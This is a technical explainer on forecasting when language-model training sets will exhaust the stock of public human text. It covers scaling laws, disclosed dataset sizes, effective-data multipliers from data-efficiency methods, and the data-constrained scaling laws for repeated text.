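# Converting data-efficiency gains into effective-data multipliers for text exhaustion forecasts

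## What an exhaustion forecast calculates

A text exhaustion forecast estimates the year in which the largest training set for a large language model will equal the usable supply of human-written text. These models, such as those behind ChatGPT, get most of their abilities from predicting the next piece of text in a large collection of human writing, much of it from the public web. Developers have enlarged that collection with nearly every generation of models, while the supply of public human text grows slowly. Training methods that let models learn more from the same text delay exhaustion by an amount that depends on the size of the gain and where it enters the forecast.

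### Tokens, loss and the scaling law

A model processes text as *tokens*, pieces of words that average about 0.8 of an English word each. The number of *unique tokens* in a training set is the set's total length in tokens, regardless of how many times the model reads it. A word that appears repeatedly in the text counts each time. An *epoch* is one full pass through the set, so a model trained for four epochs on 10 trillion unique tokens processes 40 trillion tokens.

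During training the model adjusts its *parameters*, the numbers that determine its output, so as to lower its *loss*. Loss is the average error in predicting text, and researchers measure it on held-out text, which the training set did not contain. It falls in a regular way as models and training sets grow. A *scaling law* is a formula, fitted to many training runs of different sizes, that predicts the loss. The usual form is

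L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, each read once. (Text read several times needs a correction.) E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, since nobody can predict human writing perfectly. The second term is the penalty for a finite model and the third the penalty for finite text.

In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted values close to E = 1.7, A = B = 400, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With these round values, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens has a loss of 1.7 + 0.082 + 0.159 = 1.941. Doubling the text reduces the third term to 0.131 and the loss to 1.913. Enlarging the model without limit on the original text shrinks the second term towards zero but leaves the third unchanged, so the loss approaches 1.859. If the law holds, a fixed amount of text limits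 how far the loss can fall, however much computing power is used.

Computing power nevertheless drives the demand for text. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so a run requires roughly C = 6ND floating-point operations (FLOP). The model in the example needs 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion, or about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. A developer could use the same compute to train a larger model on less text, or a smaller model on more. Hoffmann and colleagues found the lowest loss at about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio in the example, and a model with that ratio is *compute-optimal*. Keeping the ratio fixed makes N and D grow together, so a hundred times the compute calls for a model ten times as large and ten times as much text.

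### Two curves that cross

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues made a forecast for the research institute Epoch AI in *Will we run out of data?* (2022) and rebuilt it in 2024. The figures below come from the 2024 version, which consists of two curves, one for the stock of text and one for the size of the largest training sets.

The estimate of the stock starts with the number of pages in Google's index. The researchers searched for 100 words whose frequency in clean web text they knew, and used the number of results to estimate that the index holds about 250 billion pages, with a 95% interval of 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. An average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text and a token takes up about 4 bytes, so the central values give roughly 440 trillion tokens. The paper's median is 510 trillion, with an interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion, based on a simulation that draws each input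 from a range.

Much of this text is of little use for training, so Villalobos and colleagues count only 10 to 40% of it. They based that range on two filtering experiments. In one, filters removed about 30% of a web dataset; in the other, the best results came from keeping a tenth of the original crawl. Developers can also train on the same text more than once, and earlier work estimated that this can add at most 3 to 15 times the value of a single pass. Villalobos and colleagues capped the factor at 5, because 15 would take far more passes than the one to four that developers usually make.

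The calculation gives the *effective stock*, which is about 300 trillion tokens in Epoch AI's summary, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Keeping 20% of the raw text and counting it three times would give that figure (510 × 0.2 × 3 = 306), but only about 100 trillion of those tokens would be unique. The caption of the paper's main figure gives about 400 trillion (4 × 10^14). Some of the difference may come from growth of the web before the curves cross, for which the model allows 0 to 10% a year. The difference matters little because demand grows from 300 to 400 trillion tokens in about four months.

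The demand curve starts at about 10 trillion tokens in 2024. A regression on some 80 language models published from 2010 to 2024 gave growth in dataset size of 0.38 orders of magnitude a year, a factor of 2.4. The 95% interval, 0.27 to 0.48, corresponds to factors of 1.9 to 3.0. Sustaining that growth requires more compute, and chips, electricity and money may all run short. The forecast therefore includes a second projection, based on the compute that the largest training runs are expected to use. Putting N = D/20 into C = 6ND gives D = √(20C/6), which converts a compute budget into a number of tokens. The two projections agree closely until about 2030, after which the one based on compute slows down. The forecast is an equal mixture of the two.

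With the central values, demand reaches the stock when 10 × 2.4^t = 300, which gives t = ln 30 / ln 2.4, or 3.9 years after 2024. The full simulation gives a median of 2028 and an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. Using the 400 trillion figure for the stock, a compute-optimal run on all of it would take about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, roughly a thousand times what Epoch AI lists for Llama 4 Behemoth, a very large model that Meta previewed in 2025. Developers who train smaller models on more text than is compute-optimal, to make them cheaper to run, would use up the stock sooner.

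The exhaustion date is much less uncertain than the stock because demand multiplies every year. Increasing the stock tenfold, from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens, moves the crossing only from mid-2026 to early 2029.

### What exhaustion means

The exhaustion date is when a single training set becomes as large as the effective stock of public human text. Training does not use the text up, so every developer can keep training on it after that date, but D can no longer grow from public human text. To lower the loss further, a developer has to change something else in the formula or something outside it.

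One option is to shrink the model-size term by adding parameters while keeping the text fixed, which Epoch AI calls undertraining. It estimated that with 300 trillion tokens this could deliver the equivalent of up to two more orders of magnitude of compute-optimal scaling before the gains level off. They level off at the floor from the numerical example. The size of the gain is less certain than the plateau, because it depends on the ratio of tokens to parameters at which undertraining starts. With the rounded constants above and a start at 20 tokens per parameter, the gain is slightly less than one order of magnitude. If undertraining starts at the ratio that the fitted formula makes optimal at that scale, which has far more text per parameter, the gain is nearly two orders of magnitude.

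The forecast excludes text on closed platforms such as Facebook and text in messaging apps, which Villalobos and colleagues put at about a quadrillion tokens each. Adding both would delay the crossing by about a year and a half, but the researchers doubted that anyone could use this text at scale, because doing so would gravely violate privacy, its quality is probably lower, and it is split among competing companies. They saw more promise in model-generated text and in learning from other kinds of data. They expected the field to get past the bottleneck, so they were not forecasting that progress in language models would end in 2028.

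### Training sets disclosed in 2025 and 2026

Starting from 10 trillion tokens in 2024, growth of 2.4-fold a year gives 24 trillion in 2025 and 58 trillion in 2026. The figures disclosed in 2025 were higher. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens, according to Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report*, and Meta trained Llama 4 Scout on about 40 trillion, according to Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*. Neither count is purely human text, because Qwen3's includes synthetic (model-written) text and Meta described the Llama 4 mixture as text, images and video.

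The figures for 2026 are less clear. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained the larger of its two new models on 33 trillion tokens, from a corpus that *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) puts at more than 32 trillion. Tramel (2026), in *synthetic pretraining tracker*, counts 28.5 trillion for GLM-5, from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Xiaomi reports 48 trillion for MiMo-V2.5, which handles images and sound as well as text. The larger model in the series, *MiMo-V2.5-Pro*, took only 27 trillion, which suggests that a good part of the 48 trillion is not text. The highest figure from a developer comes from MiniMax, also Chinese, which said when it released its M3 model that it can now scale training data "to the order of 100 trillion tokens". That data mixes text with images and other material, and the statement doesn't make clear whether M3 itself was trained on that much. Epoch AI also lists 150 trillion for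 OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but that appears to be an estimate rather than a disclosed figure.

These numbers need correcting before they go on the demand curve, and the largest correction is for synthetic text. By Tramel's count, more than 8 trillion of the 17 trillion tokens used to train Arcee's Trinity Large are synthetic. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on a family of fully open models, describes about 10 trillion synthetic tokens. Synthetic text enlarges the training set without drawing directly on the stock, although much of it is human text that a model has rephrased. NVIDIA made 2.1 trillion tokens for Nemotron-3 Nano by rephrasing web pages it already had.

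Repetition can also inflate token counts. Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (2026), a series built on Epoch AI's records, defines training data size as unique data points, but a company's reported token count may include repeated passes over the same data. Differences between tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, matter less. *Motif 3* (2026) reports 12.5 trillion tokens, which would be more than 15 trillion under other tokenizers. Demand grows by that proportion in under three months.

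The selection of models is the hardest problem to correct, because all these figures come from developers who release their models' weights, and the largest training sets may well belong to companies that publish nothing. Villalobos and colleagues had to leave out GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra for that reason. The small difference between Qwen3's 36 trillion and DeepSeek's 33 trillion could mean that demand for text has slowed, or only that the fastest growth is undisclosed. A separate Epoch AI page says language datasets grow 3.7-fold a year. At that rate, 10 trillion in 2024 would become nearly 140 trillion in 2026, well above anything a developer has clearly said it trained on, so 2.4-fold looks like the better guide to the disclosed sets.

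Projecting forward from these numbers gives about the same date as the 2024 median. With the same stock of 300 trillion tokens and the same 2.4-fold annual growth, a training set of 33 trillion tokens in mid-2026 would match the stock in size around the start of 2029, and one of 48 trillion would do so in the second half of 2028. If MiniMax's 100 trillion tokens were all human text, the date would be autumn 2027.

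### Where a gain in data efficiency enters

The crossing condition has three inputs. Call the largest training set today D₀, the yearly growth factor of demand g and the effective stock S. Exhaustion then comes after t years, when

D₀ × g^t = S

Suppose a training method reaches a loss that the ordinary recipe would need m times as much text to reach. In the scaling law, mD then replaces D. A forecaster can apply m to either the stock or demand. With m = 2, applying it to the stock makes the 300 trillion tokens equivalent to 600 trillion, and the condition becomes D₀ × g^t = mS. Applying it to demand means that a model that would have needed 300 trillion tokens in 2028 now needs 150 trillion, and the condition becomes D₀ × g^t / m = S. The two equations are equivalent and give the same date, but applying m to both the stock and demand would count the gain twice.

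Whether to apply a data-efficiency gain to the stock of text or to demand depends on how developers use it. The forecast applies its repetition factor to the stock, which suits any method that developers turn to mainly when they run short of text. If they adopt a method as soon as it works, and use it to train on less text than they otherwise would, the gain belongs with demand. Adjusting demand takes more care because the 2.4-fold growth rate comes from the training sets of developers who were already using the better methods of their day, so the trend may already include some of the gain.

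## Measuring a method's gain in equivalent unique text

Researchers judge a training method by the loss it reaches, but forecasting text exhaustion requires counting tokens. The multiplier m converts loss into tokens, and measuring it requires a baseline recipe and a curve fitted to that recipe's losses.

### The procedure

1. Choose a baseline recipe, meaning a set of rules for training a model on whatever amount of text is available.
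2. Train with it at several counts of unique tokens, tune the settings each time, and record the lowest loss at each count.
3. Fit the *reference curve* L(D) = A/D^α + E through those points.
4. Train with the new method on D unique tokens and measure its loss L on the same held-out text.
5. Invert the curve to get the *effective data*, D′ = (A/(L − E))^(1/α).
6. Report m = D′/D.

Step 5 rearranges step 3 by subtracting E from both sides and solving for the amount of data. It has a solution only if L is above E, because the baseline's loss stays above E however much text it has. Here α is the exponent on data, which the full scaling law calls β, and E also includes any loss due to the model's finite size.

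Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, applied this procedure to web text at 200 million, 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens. Their baseline repeats the text and uses a larger model, which is the usual response to a shortage of text. At each token count and model size, they adjusted the number of epochs and the learning rate (the size of each training step) until no neighbouring setting gave a lower loss. Models with 600 million parameters slightly beat those with 1.4 billion at every token count, so the reference curve is fitted to the 600-million results. The curve has three unknowns, and there are only four points to fit them.

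### Effective data transferred

The idea comes from Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), who measured in *Scaling Laws for Transfer* how much a model gains from reading English before it learns to predict Python code. They trained some models on Python alone and others on English first, then found how much Python a model of the same size trained from scratch would need to match each pre-trained one. The "effective data transferred" is that amount minus the Python the pre-trained model actually saw. If D_F is the Python seen and D_T is the data transferred, their effective data multiplier is (D_F + D_T)/D_F, which is the same quantity as m.

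The multipliers could be enormous. For a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, the transferred data was about 1,000 times the Python it had seen. But they were far from constant. While Python was scarce, the results followed

D_T = 19,000 × D_F^0.18 × N^0.38

so ten times as much Python cut the multiplier by a factor of about 6.6, and a model ten times as large raised it by about 2.4. Once Python was plentiful, small models that had read English first did worse than fresh ones, which puts m below 1. The calculation also treats the 24 billion characters of English as free, which is reasonable for someone short of Python but not for someone short of text.

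Hernandez and colleagues suggested that effective data might also serve to compare architectures and algorithms, and data-efficiency papers now use it that way.

### A worked inversion

In a follow-up, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, print the reference curve for the standard recipe:

L(D) = 1.30/D^0.23 + 1.89, with D in billions of tokens

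At 0.2 billion tokens it gives a loss of 3.77. The 2025 paper estimates that stronger regularization (settings that discourage a model from memorizing its training text) can lower the loss to 3.43, and that also averaging many such models can lower it to 3.17.

A loss of 3.43 is 3.43 − 1.89 = 1.54 above the asymptote. Raising 1.30/1.54 = 0.844 to the power 1/0.23, or about 4.35, gives 0.479 billion tokens, so the multiplier is 0.479/0.2 = 2.4. For a loss of 3.17, the same steps give a ratio of 1.30/1.28 = 1.016, 1.07 billion tokens, and a multiplier of 5.3.

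Kim and colleagues report 2.29 and 5.17, which are 3 to 4% lower. Rounding explains the gap, and most of it seems to come from rounding the token count. They describe a later experiment on the same data as using 209 million tokens, not 200 million. Dividing by 0.209 gives 2.29 and 5.12. With 209 million tokens, the curve also gives a baseline loss of 3.75, matching their measurement. The remaining 1% difference in the larger multiplier would disappear if the unrounded loss were 3.167.

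### How errors in loss become errors in text

A small error in loss, δL, changes the multiplier by a proportion of roughly

δm/m ≈ −δL/(α(L − E))

Because 1/α is about 4.3, the inversion magnifies any error in the loss. At a loss of 3.17, an error of 0.02 changes the multiplier m by about 7%. Lowering the loss to 3.15 raises m from 5.3 to 5.7, and raising it to 3.19 lowers m to 5.0. At a loss of 3.43, the same error changes m by a little under 6%.

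An error of 0.02 is realistic. When Kim and colleagues trained five copies of a 300-million-parameter model with different random starting points and data orders, the losses had a standard deviation of 0.008. The 3.43 is the asymptote of a curve fitted to four model sizes, not a measured loss, and refitting the curve with three different random seeds moved it by up to 0.02. The 3.17 is less certain because it takes two rounds of curve fitting, first over the number of models averaged and then over their size. The seed test did not cover this procedure, and Kim and colleagues advise treating all their asymptotes as rough estimates. An uncertainty of 7% on the 5.17 is therefore probably too small.

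The magnification gets worse as datasets grow, since L − E shrinks. On the published curve, the baseline's loss is only 0.12 above the asymptote at 30 trillion tokens, about the size of the larger training sets disclosed in 2025 and 2026. A further drop of 0.02 would correspond to more than twice as much text. Hernandez and colleagues had the same problem when Python data was plentiful. Their curves almost overlapped, and they called the estimate "poorly conditioned".

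The asymptote E is another source of error, and its effect depends on whether D′ falls inside the range of the fit. Suppose E were 1.96, the highest value in the three data-scaling fits of Kim and colleagues, instead of 1.89. A curve with that asymptote, a numerator of about 1.23 and an exponent of about 0.242 gives the same losses at 0.2 and 1.6 billion tokens and stays within about 0.002 of the original in between. Inverting this curve instead of the original changes both multipliers by less than 1%. Outside that range, the curves diverge. A loss of 2.03 corresponds to 16 trillion tokens on the original curve and about 140 trillion on the alternative, and four points between 0.2 and 1.6 billion tokens aren't enough to determine which is right.

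The 2025 paper compares its best recipe with the standard one at four token counts, but only the smallest gives a multiplier by interpolation. The other three require extrapolation. At 200 million tokens, a multiplier of 5.17 puts D′ at about 1.1 billion, which is within the range where the baseline was trained. At 400 million tokens, the same multiplier requires the baseline's loss at 2.1 billion, which is outside that range.

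The estimate also depends on the choice of formula. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) fits several formulas to the same 20 baseline runs and inverts each one. The resulting estimates "vary substantially", though the differences generally shrink as the amount of unique text increases. For its main results, the paper uses the formula that did best on goodness of fit, on predicting runs left out of the fit, and on the data of Kim and colleagues.

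### When the multiplier is the same at every data size

A forecast needs the value of m at trillions of tokens, but the experiments use a few billion at most. Extrapolating m to that scale is safe only if it doesn't change with D.

Write the baseline's curve as A₁/D^α + E. If the multiplier is m at every data size, the method's loss on D tokens always equals the baseline's loss on mD tokens:

L₂(D) = A₁/(mD)^α + E = (A₁/m^α)/D^α + E

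So the method's curve must have the same exponent and the same asymptote as the baseline's, and only the numerator can differ. Calling that numerator A₂ gives A₂ = A₁/m^α, and therefore

m = (A₁/A₂)^(1/α)

Conversely, if two curves share α and E, setting their losses equal gives this m for every D.

Kim and colleagues state the condition but print the ratio inverted, as (A₂/A₁)^(1/α), with A₂ belonging to the better method. This must be a mistake. A method with m = 5.17 and α = 0.23 has a numerator of about 0.89, and the baseline's is 1.30. Dividing the baseline's numerator by the method's and raising the result to 1/α gives about 5.2. The printed formula gives 0.19, which would make the better method look five times worse.

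Their three recipes come close to meeting the condition. The fitted exponents range from 0.23 to 0.24 and the asymptotes from 1.89 to 1.96. There is also a theoretical reason to expect a common asymptote. If every recipe would predict text as well as possible given unlimited data and compute, each one's loss would approach the entropy of the text, the unpredictability that no model can remove. There is no similar reason to expect a common exponent.

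Even small differences between the method's constants and the baseline's may matter. The table starts from m = 5.17 at 0.2 billion tokens and changes one constant of the method's curve at a time, keeping the baseline at α = 0.23 and E = 1.89.

| Method's curve | m at 0.2 billion | m at 1.6 billion | m at 30 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same exponent and asymptote | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Exponent 0.24 | 5.2 | 5.7 | 8.7 |
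| Exponent 0.22 | 5.2 | 4.7 | 3.1 |
| Asymptote 1.87 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 16 |
| Asymptote 1.91 | 5.2 | 5.0 | 2.1 |

When only the exponents differ, m is proportional to D^(α₂/α₁ − 1), where α₁ is the baseline's exponent and α₂ the method's. A difference of 0.01 between the exponents changes m by about 10% for every tenfold increase in data, and this compounds over the five orders of magnitude between the experiments and a large training set. A difference in asymptotes has a larger effect. If the method's asymptote is lower, the method eventually reaches losses that the baseline can't reach with any amount of text, and m goes to infinity. If the method's asymptote is higher, m eventually falls below 1.

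In the column for 1.6 billion tokens, all five cases lie between 4.7 and 5.7, and an error of 0.02 in the loss changes m by about 11%. The experiments are therefore consistent with a constant multiplier, but also with one that falls to 2 or rises to 16 at the size of a frontier training set.

### What the comparison holds fixed

Two people can invert the scaling law correctly and still get different multipliers for the same model if they make different assumptions about how large the baseline can grow. In the earlier example, a 70-billion-parameter model was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With the same rounded constants for the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues (E = 1.7, A = B = 400), enlarging that model without limit lowers its loss from 1.941 to 1.859. If the baseline must stay at 70 billion parameters, it needs about 13 times as much text to match that loss, so m is about 13. If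 it can grow with the text, at 20 tokens per parameter, it needs about 4 times as much, so m is about 4. If it can also grow without limit, it needs no extra text and m = 1, because the improvement came only from model size.

Kim and colleagues fix only the text, not model size or compute. Their follow-up fixes the model at 300 million parameters but still allows unlimited compute. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, fix both model size and compute. They study a developer who has plenty of general web text but only 4 million tokens from a target domain, such as mathematics or code. Every run trains a 150-million-parameter model on 4 billion tokens in total. They test replay, which mixes general text back in while the model trains on the target text.

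The reference curve comes from training runs with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 million target tokens, using a simple recipe that spreads the target text evenly through training. Each run repeats the target text 32 times, so at 64 million tokens it fills half the training budget. Adding target text therefore leaves less room for general text, and the curve reflects both changes. Replay during fine-tuning had the same effect as having 1.09 to 1.87 times as much target text, depending on the domain. These multipliers apply only to the scarce text, which is about a thousandth of what the model reads, so a forecaster can't apply them to the whole stock of text.

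The replay paper also adds a step. Kotha and Liang invert the reference curve for two recipes and report the ratio of their effective data, so neither has to be the recipe that produced the curve. For losses L₁ and L₂ the ratio is

((L₁ − E)/(L₂ − E))^(1/α)

The numerator A cancels, so the only fitted parameters left are the exponent and the asymptote. Kim and colleagues use the same ratio in their 2026 paper, where adding rephrased copies of the training text lowers the loss of a 300-million-parameter model from 3.55 to 3.41. The formula gives (1.66/1.52)^4.35 = 1.47, and they report 1.48. They say the result is similar whichever of their three earlier curves is used as the reference, as expected, since the curves' exponents and asymptotes are so alike.

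The normalization makes it easy to lose track of the baseline, though. The model with a loss of 3.41 has a multiplier of 1.48 over a well-regularized model of the same size and about 2.4 over the standard recipe. The 2.4 already includes the gain from regularization, so a forecaster who multiplied it by the 2.29 from the earlier paper would count that gain twice.

A poorly tuned baseline can produce a large multiplier on its own. In Kotha and Liang's mathematics experiments, lowering the learning rate only over the last tenth of training, when the model reads the target text, was worth 28 times as much target text as lowering it throughout. That is far more than replay achieved, though the figure must involve some extrapolation because the curve was fitted over only a sixteenfold range. Kim and colleagues' baseline has a milder version of the problem. They note that their 1.4-billion-parameter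 model had an unusual shape, with fewer layers than the 600-million one, and that a better architecture would probably improve the baseline, although they expect it to help their other recipes too.

Even at a fixed model size, the multiplier depends on more than the method. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) extends the usual scaling law to derived tokens, meaning repeated, paraphrased or otherwise model-generated text, by counting each as a fraction η of a fresh token. With R derived tokens for every fresh one, the multiplier is 1 + ηR, so three derived tokens per fresh token at η = 0.5 would give 2.5. But in that law η depends on model size, tokens per parameter and R, so a multiplier measured on a small model may not hold for a large one.

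### Fitted limits and trained models

The figures 2.29 and 5.17 compare a method's estimated limit, as model size or the number of models averaged grows without end, with the best baseline models actually found. Nobody has trained models at that limit. The baseline has no such limit to estimate because its loss starts to rise when the model gets too large.

Kim and colleagues also give figures without the extrapolation. Their best single model, with 1.4 billion parameters, reached a multiplier of 2.09, and an average of five such models reached 3.75. Extrapolating to the limit raises the single-model multiplier by only about 10%. It raises the averaged multiplier by nearly 40%, to 5.17, and this limit is the less certain of the two. For a demonstrated gain, 3.75 is the better starting point, because 5.17 is an estimate of what the method could do with unlimited compute.

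*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* compares the new method's limiting loss with the baseline's. The baseline uses strong regularization, so its loss keeps falling toward a limit as the model grows. This makes the comparison more even and harder for the new method, but the calculation then relies on two fitted limits instead of one.

### Loss or benchmark scores

The largest multiplier in the 2025 paper, 17.5, comes from test scores. Kim and colleagues took an existing model with 3 billion parameters and trained it further on mathematical text. Eight copies trained on 4 billion tokens and averaged together scored 40.6% across three mathematics benchmarks, while one model trained in the default way on the full 73 billion tokens scored 39.2%. The multiplier is simply the ratio of the two dataset sizes. (73/4 is 18.25, so the 4 billion is presumably rounded as well.)

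This comparison rests on two points rather than a reference curve. Since the averaged models scored higher, the default recipe might have needed even more than 73 billion tokens to match them. On the other hand, a good part of the gain came from better settings. With the same 4 billion tokens, smaller batches and four epochs raised a single model from 30.6% to 35.8%, and the 73-billion-token run used neither setting. The 17.5 is also specific to mathematical text and to a model already trained on a great deal of other text, so it is not comparable with the 5.17.

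Loss is more practical than benchmark scores at the model sizes used in most of these experiments. It falls smoothly with more data, so a curve can be fitted and inverted, whereas Kotha and Liang's 150-million-parameter models did no better than chance on benchmarks. The scaling law also predicts loss, so a loss-based multiplier m can be applied directly by replacing D with mD. A benchmark multiplier would need its own curve of scores against tokens.

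A method can lower the loss without making the model more useful. Kim and colleagues checked for this by choosing their recipes on loss alone and only then testing the models on three standard benchmarks. Models with lower loss made fewer errors on average, and the best averaged model beat the best baseline model by about 9%. These results support using loss to rank methods, but they don't establish that a method worth 5.17 times the text in loss is worth the same multiple in benchmark scores, because nobody fitted a reference curve to the scores.

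## Repeated text and the data-constrained scaling law

The simplest way to get more from a fixed amount of text is to train on it several times. The scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues does not account for the effect of repetition, because it treats every token as new. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard correction, a formula for the effective data D′ from a given number of epochs.

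### The value of each repetition

Let U be the number of unique tokens and R the number of repetitions, which is one less than the number of epochs. Muennighoff and colleagues assume that each repetition is worth a fixed fraction δ less than the pass before it. The first pass contributes U tokens, the first repetition (1 − δ)U, the second (1 − δ)²U, and so on. Adding up this series gives

D′ = U + U × ((1 − δ)/δ) × (1 − (1 − δ)^R)

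They write R* for the factor (1 − δ)/δ. If δ is small, (1 − δ)^R is close to exp(−R/R*), and the formula becomes

D′ = U + U R* (1 − exp(−R/R*))

so the multiplier is m = 1 + R*(1 − exp(−R/R*)).

When R is much smaller than R*, m is close to 1 + R, so repeated text is almost as good as new. As R grows, m approaches 1 + R*. The fitted value of R* is 15.39, which gives m a ceiling of 16.4 and makes δ about 6%. (The paper's main text gives the loss per repetition as 1 − 1/R*, or 94%, but the derivation in its appendix shows that this is the share that remains.) The multiplier is 3.7 for four epochs, 4.5 for five and 10.6 for 16. Over 16 epochs, the average repeated token is worth 64% of a fresh one, but a further pass would be worth less than 40% of the first.

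The law treats parameters in the same way, because a small text can't make full use of a very large model. Let U_N be the compute-optimal model size for U tokens, which is about U/20. A model with N parameters has an excess of R_N = N/U_N − 1, and its effective size is

N′ = U_N + U_N R_N* (1 − exp(−R_N/R_N*))

The fitted R_N* is 5.31, so no model counts as more than 6.3 times the compute-optimal size. N′ and D′ then replace N and D in the scaling law.

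This second correction matters because, in the demand curve, models grow along with their training text. Suppose a developer trains for four epochs and also makes the model 3.7 times larger, as it would with 3.7 times as much fresh text. Under the law, the model counts as only 3.1 times larger, and the loss matches that of a compute-optimal run on 3.4 times as much fresh text. The same calculation reduces the multiplier for 16 epochs from 10.6 to 7.4 and the ceiling from 16.4 to 9.8.

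### The 2023 experiments

Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters on text from C4, a cleaned web crawl. They trained for up to 1,500 epochs and on up to 900 billion tokens, including repeats. In one set of experiments they fixed the unique text at 100 million, 400 million or 1.5 billion tokens and varied the model size and the number of epochs. In another they fixed the compute and total tokens and varied how many of those tokens were unique.

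The largest test used a model with 8.7 billion parameters. Its loss was only 0.5% higher after four epochs on 44 billion unique tokens than after one epoch on 178 billion. Inverting the paper's scaling law converts that difference into a multiplier of about 3.3. This falls between the 3.7 given by the formula for D′ alone and the 3.1 given by the full law, which corrects for excess parameters.

Scores on language tasks followed a similar pattern. Models with 2.8 billion parameters, trained on 55 billion tokens in total, averaged 20.9% over 19 tasks with one epoch and 20.6% with four, on a scale where random guessing scores zero. The average fell to 19.2% with 14 epochs and 14.1% with 44.

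### Runs that overfit

Under the formula, more epochs never raise the loss. But real models eventually *overfit*, meaning they memorize details of the training text and get worse at predicting other text. With 100 million unique tokens, the loss was lowest at roughly 20 to 60 times the epochs and parameters of a compute-optimal single pass, and rose beyond that. The formula gives a multiplier of 15.4 for 44 epochs, but in the large runs with that many epochs, the loss began to rise partway through training.

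Muennighoff and colleagues fitted the constants to 182 runs, after removing the overfitted ones they could identify. They used 296 runs, 114 more, to fit an alternative formula that allows overfitting. They argued that the omission does little harm in practice, since a developer can avoid overfitting by stopping training early or choosing a smaller model, and they expected better regularization to prevent it. That is a fair defence of the formula at a few epochs, but a weak basis for the ceiling, because reaching a multiplier of even 15 takes 38 epochs.

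The value of R* also depends heavily on details of the formula. If only repeated text loses value and extra parameters do not, the same 182 runs give an R* of 2.9, and the fit is only slightly worse. If the exact series replaces the exponential approximation, the fit is slightly better, but each repetition loses only about 1% of its value, which corresponds to an R* of about 95. The ceiling could therefore be 3.9, 16.4 or 96. The first two ceilings correspond to R* values of 2.9 and 15.4, which are probably the source of the 3-to-15 range from which the 2024 forecast took its cap of 5. The runs are not enough to choose among the three versions, because a disappointing result from a large model trained for many epochs could be due to either the repetition or the model's size. The versions agree much more closely at four epochs, where they give 2.9, 3.7 and 3.9.

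### New fits in 2026

*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) identifies a second fault in the scaling law. Muennighoff and colleagues took its basic constants (E, A, B, α and β) from data points published by Hoffmann's team, not from their own runs. Those constants explain only 71% of the variation among the 29 single-epoch runs, which repeat no data. Constants refitted to those runs explain 99%. With the refitted constants, R_N* rises from 5.31 to about 3,300, so the penalty for excess parameters practically disappears. The advice on spending extra compute changes from training smaller models for more epochs to training larger models for fewer. The multiplier from the 8.7-billion-parameter test rises slightly, from 3.3 to 3.5.

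Lovelace and colleagues also trained several hundred models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens, for up to 16 epochs. They ran the whole grid at two strengths of *weight decay*, a form of regularization that pulls parameters towards zero. Refitting the 2023 formula to these runs gives an R* of 7.8 at the usual strength of 0.1 and 14.0 at a strong setting of 1.0. They also refitted it to 158 of the runs that Muennighoff and colleagues published, this time including runs of up to 64 epochs. The table converts each value of R* into multipliers.

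| Fit | R* | 4 epochs | 5 epochs | 16 epochs | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues, main fit | 15.4 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 10.6 | 16.4 |
| Same runs, only data loses value | 2.9 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Same runs, exact series | 95 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 14.8 | 96 |
| Lovelace and colleagues, weight decay 0.1 | 7.8 | 3.5 | 4.1 | 7.6 | 8.8 |
| Lovelace and colleagues, weight decay 1.0 | 14.0 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 10.2 | 15.0 |
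| 2023 runs refitted, only data loses value | 23.8 | 3.8 | 4.7 | 12.1 | 24.8 |
| 2023 runs refitted, data and parameters | 38.7 | 3.9 | 4.8 | 13.4 | 39.7 |

The four-epoch column is fairly stable, but a good R* is hard to define when the formula itself fits badly. With the usual weight decay it explains only 58% of the variation among the repeated runs. Lovelace and colleagues replaced it with a law that counts repeated tokens as fresh and adds a separate penalty for overfitting:

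L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P × R × N/U

The penalty grows with the number of repetitions and with the size of the model relative to its unique text. This version has one new constant, P, and explains 95% of the variation. A version with four new constants explains more than 99%. Its penalty is P × R^δ × (N/U^γ)^κ, where δ is an exponent, not the loss per repetition. In that version δ is 1.7, so each repetition adds a larger penalty than the one before. Strong weight decay lowers P in the simpler version by about 70%.

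They tested the new law against the 2023 law by training the model that was optimal under each for a given amount of unique data and compute. With 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP, the optimal model under the 2023 law had 950 million parameters and trained for seven epochs. Under the new law, it had 2.2 billion parameters and trained for three epochs. The larger model had a lower perplexity (the exponential of the loss), at 17.7 compared with 19.3.

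Part of the overfitting in these grids comes from keeping the training settings fixed as model size, amount of text and number of epochs change. Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, tuned weight decay and learning rate separately for 110 combinations of model size, unique tokens (25 million to 400 million) and epochs. The best weight decay rose with the number of epochs to the power 0.66, so going from 4 epochs to 16 raises the best value about 2.5 times. On 100 million tokens with fixed settings, loss reached its minimum of 3.35 at about 10^19 FLOP and rose with more compute. With adjusted settings and the option of averaging several models, loss was 3.27 at that budget and kept falling with more compute.

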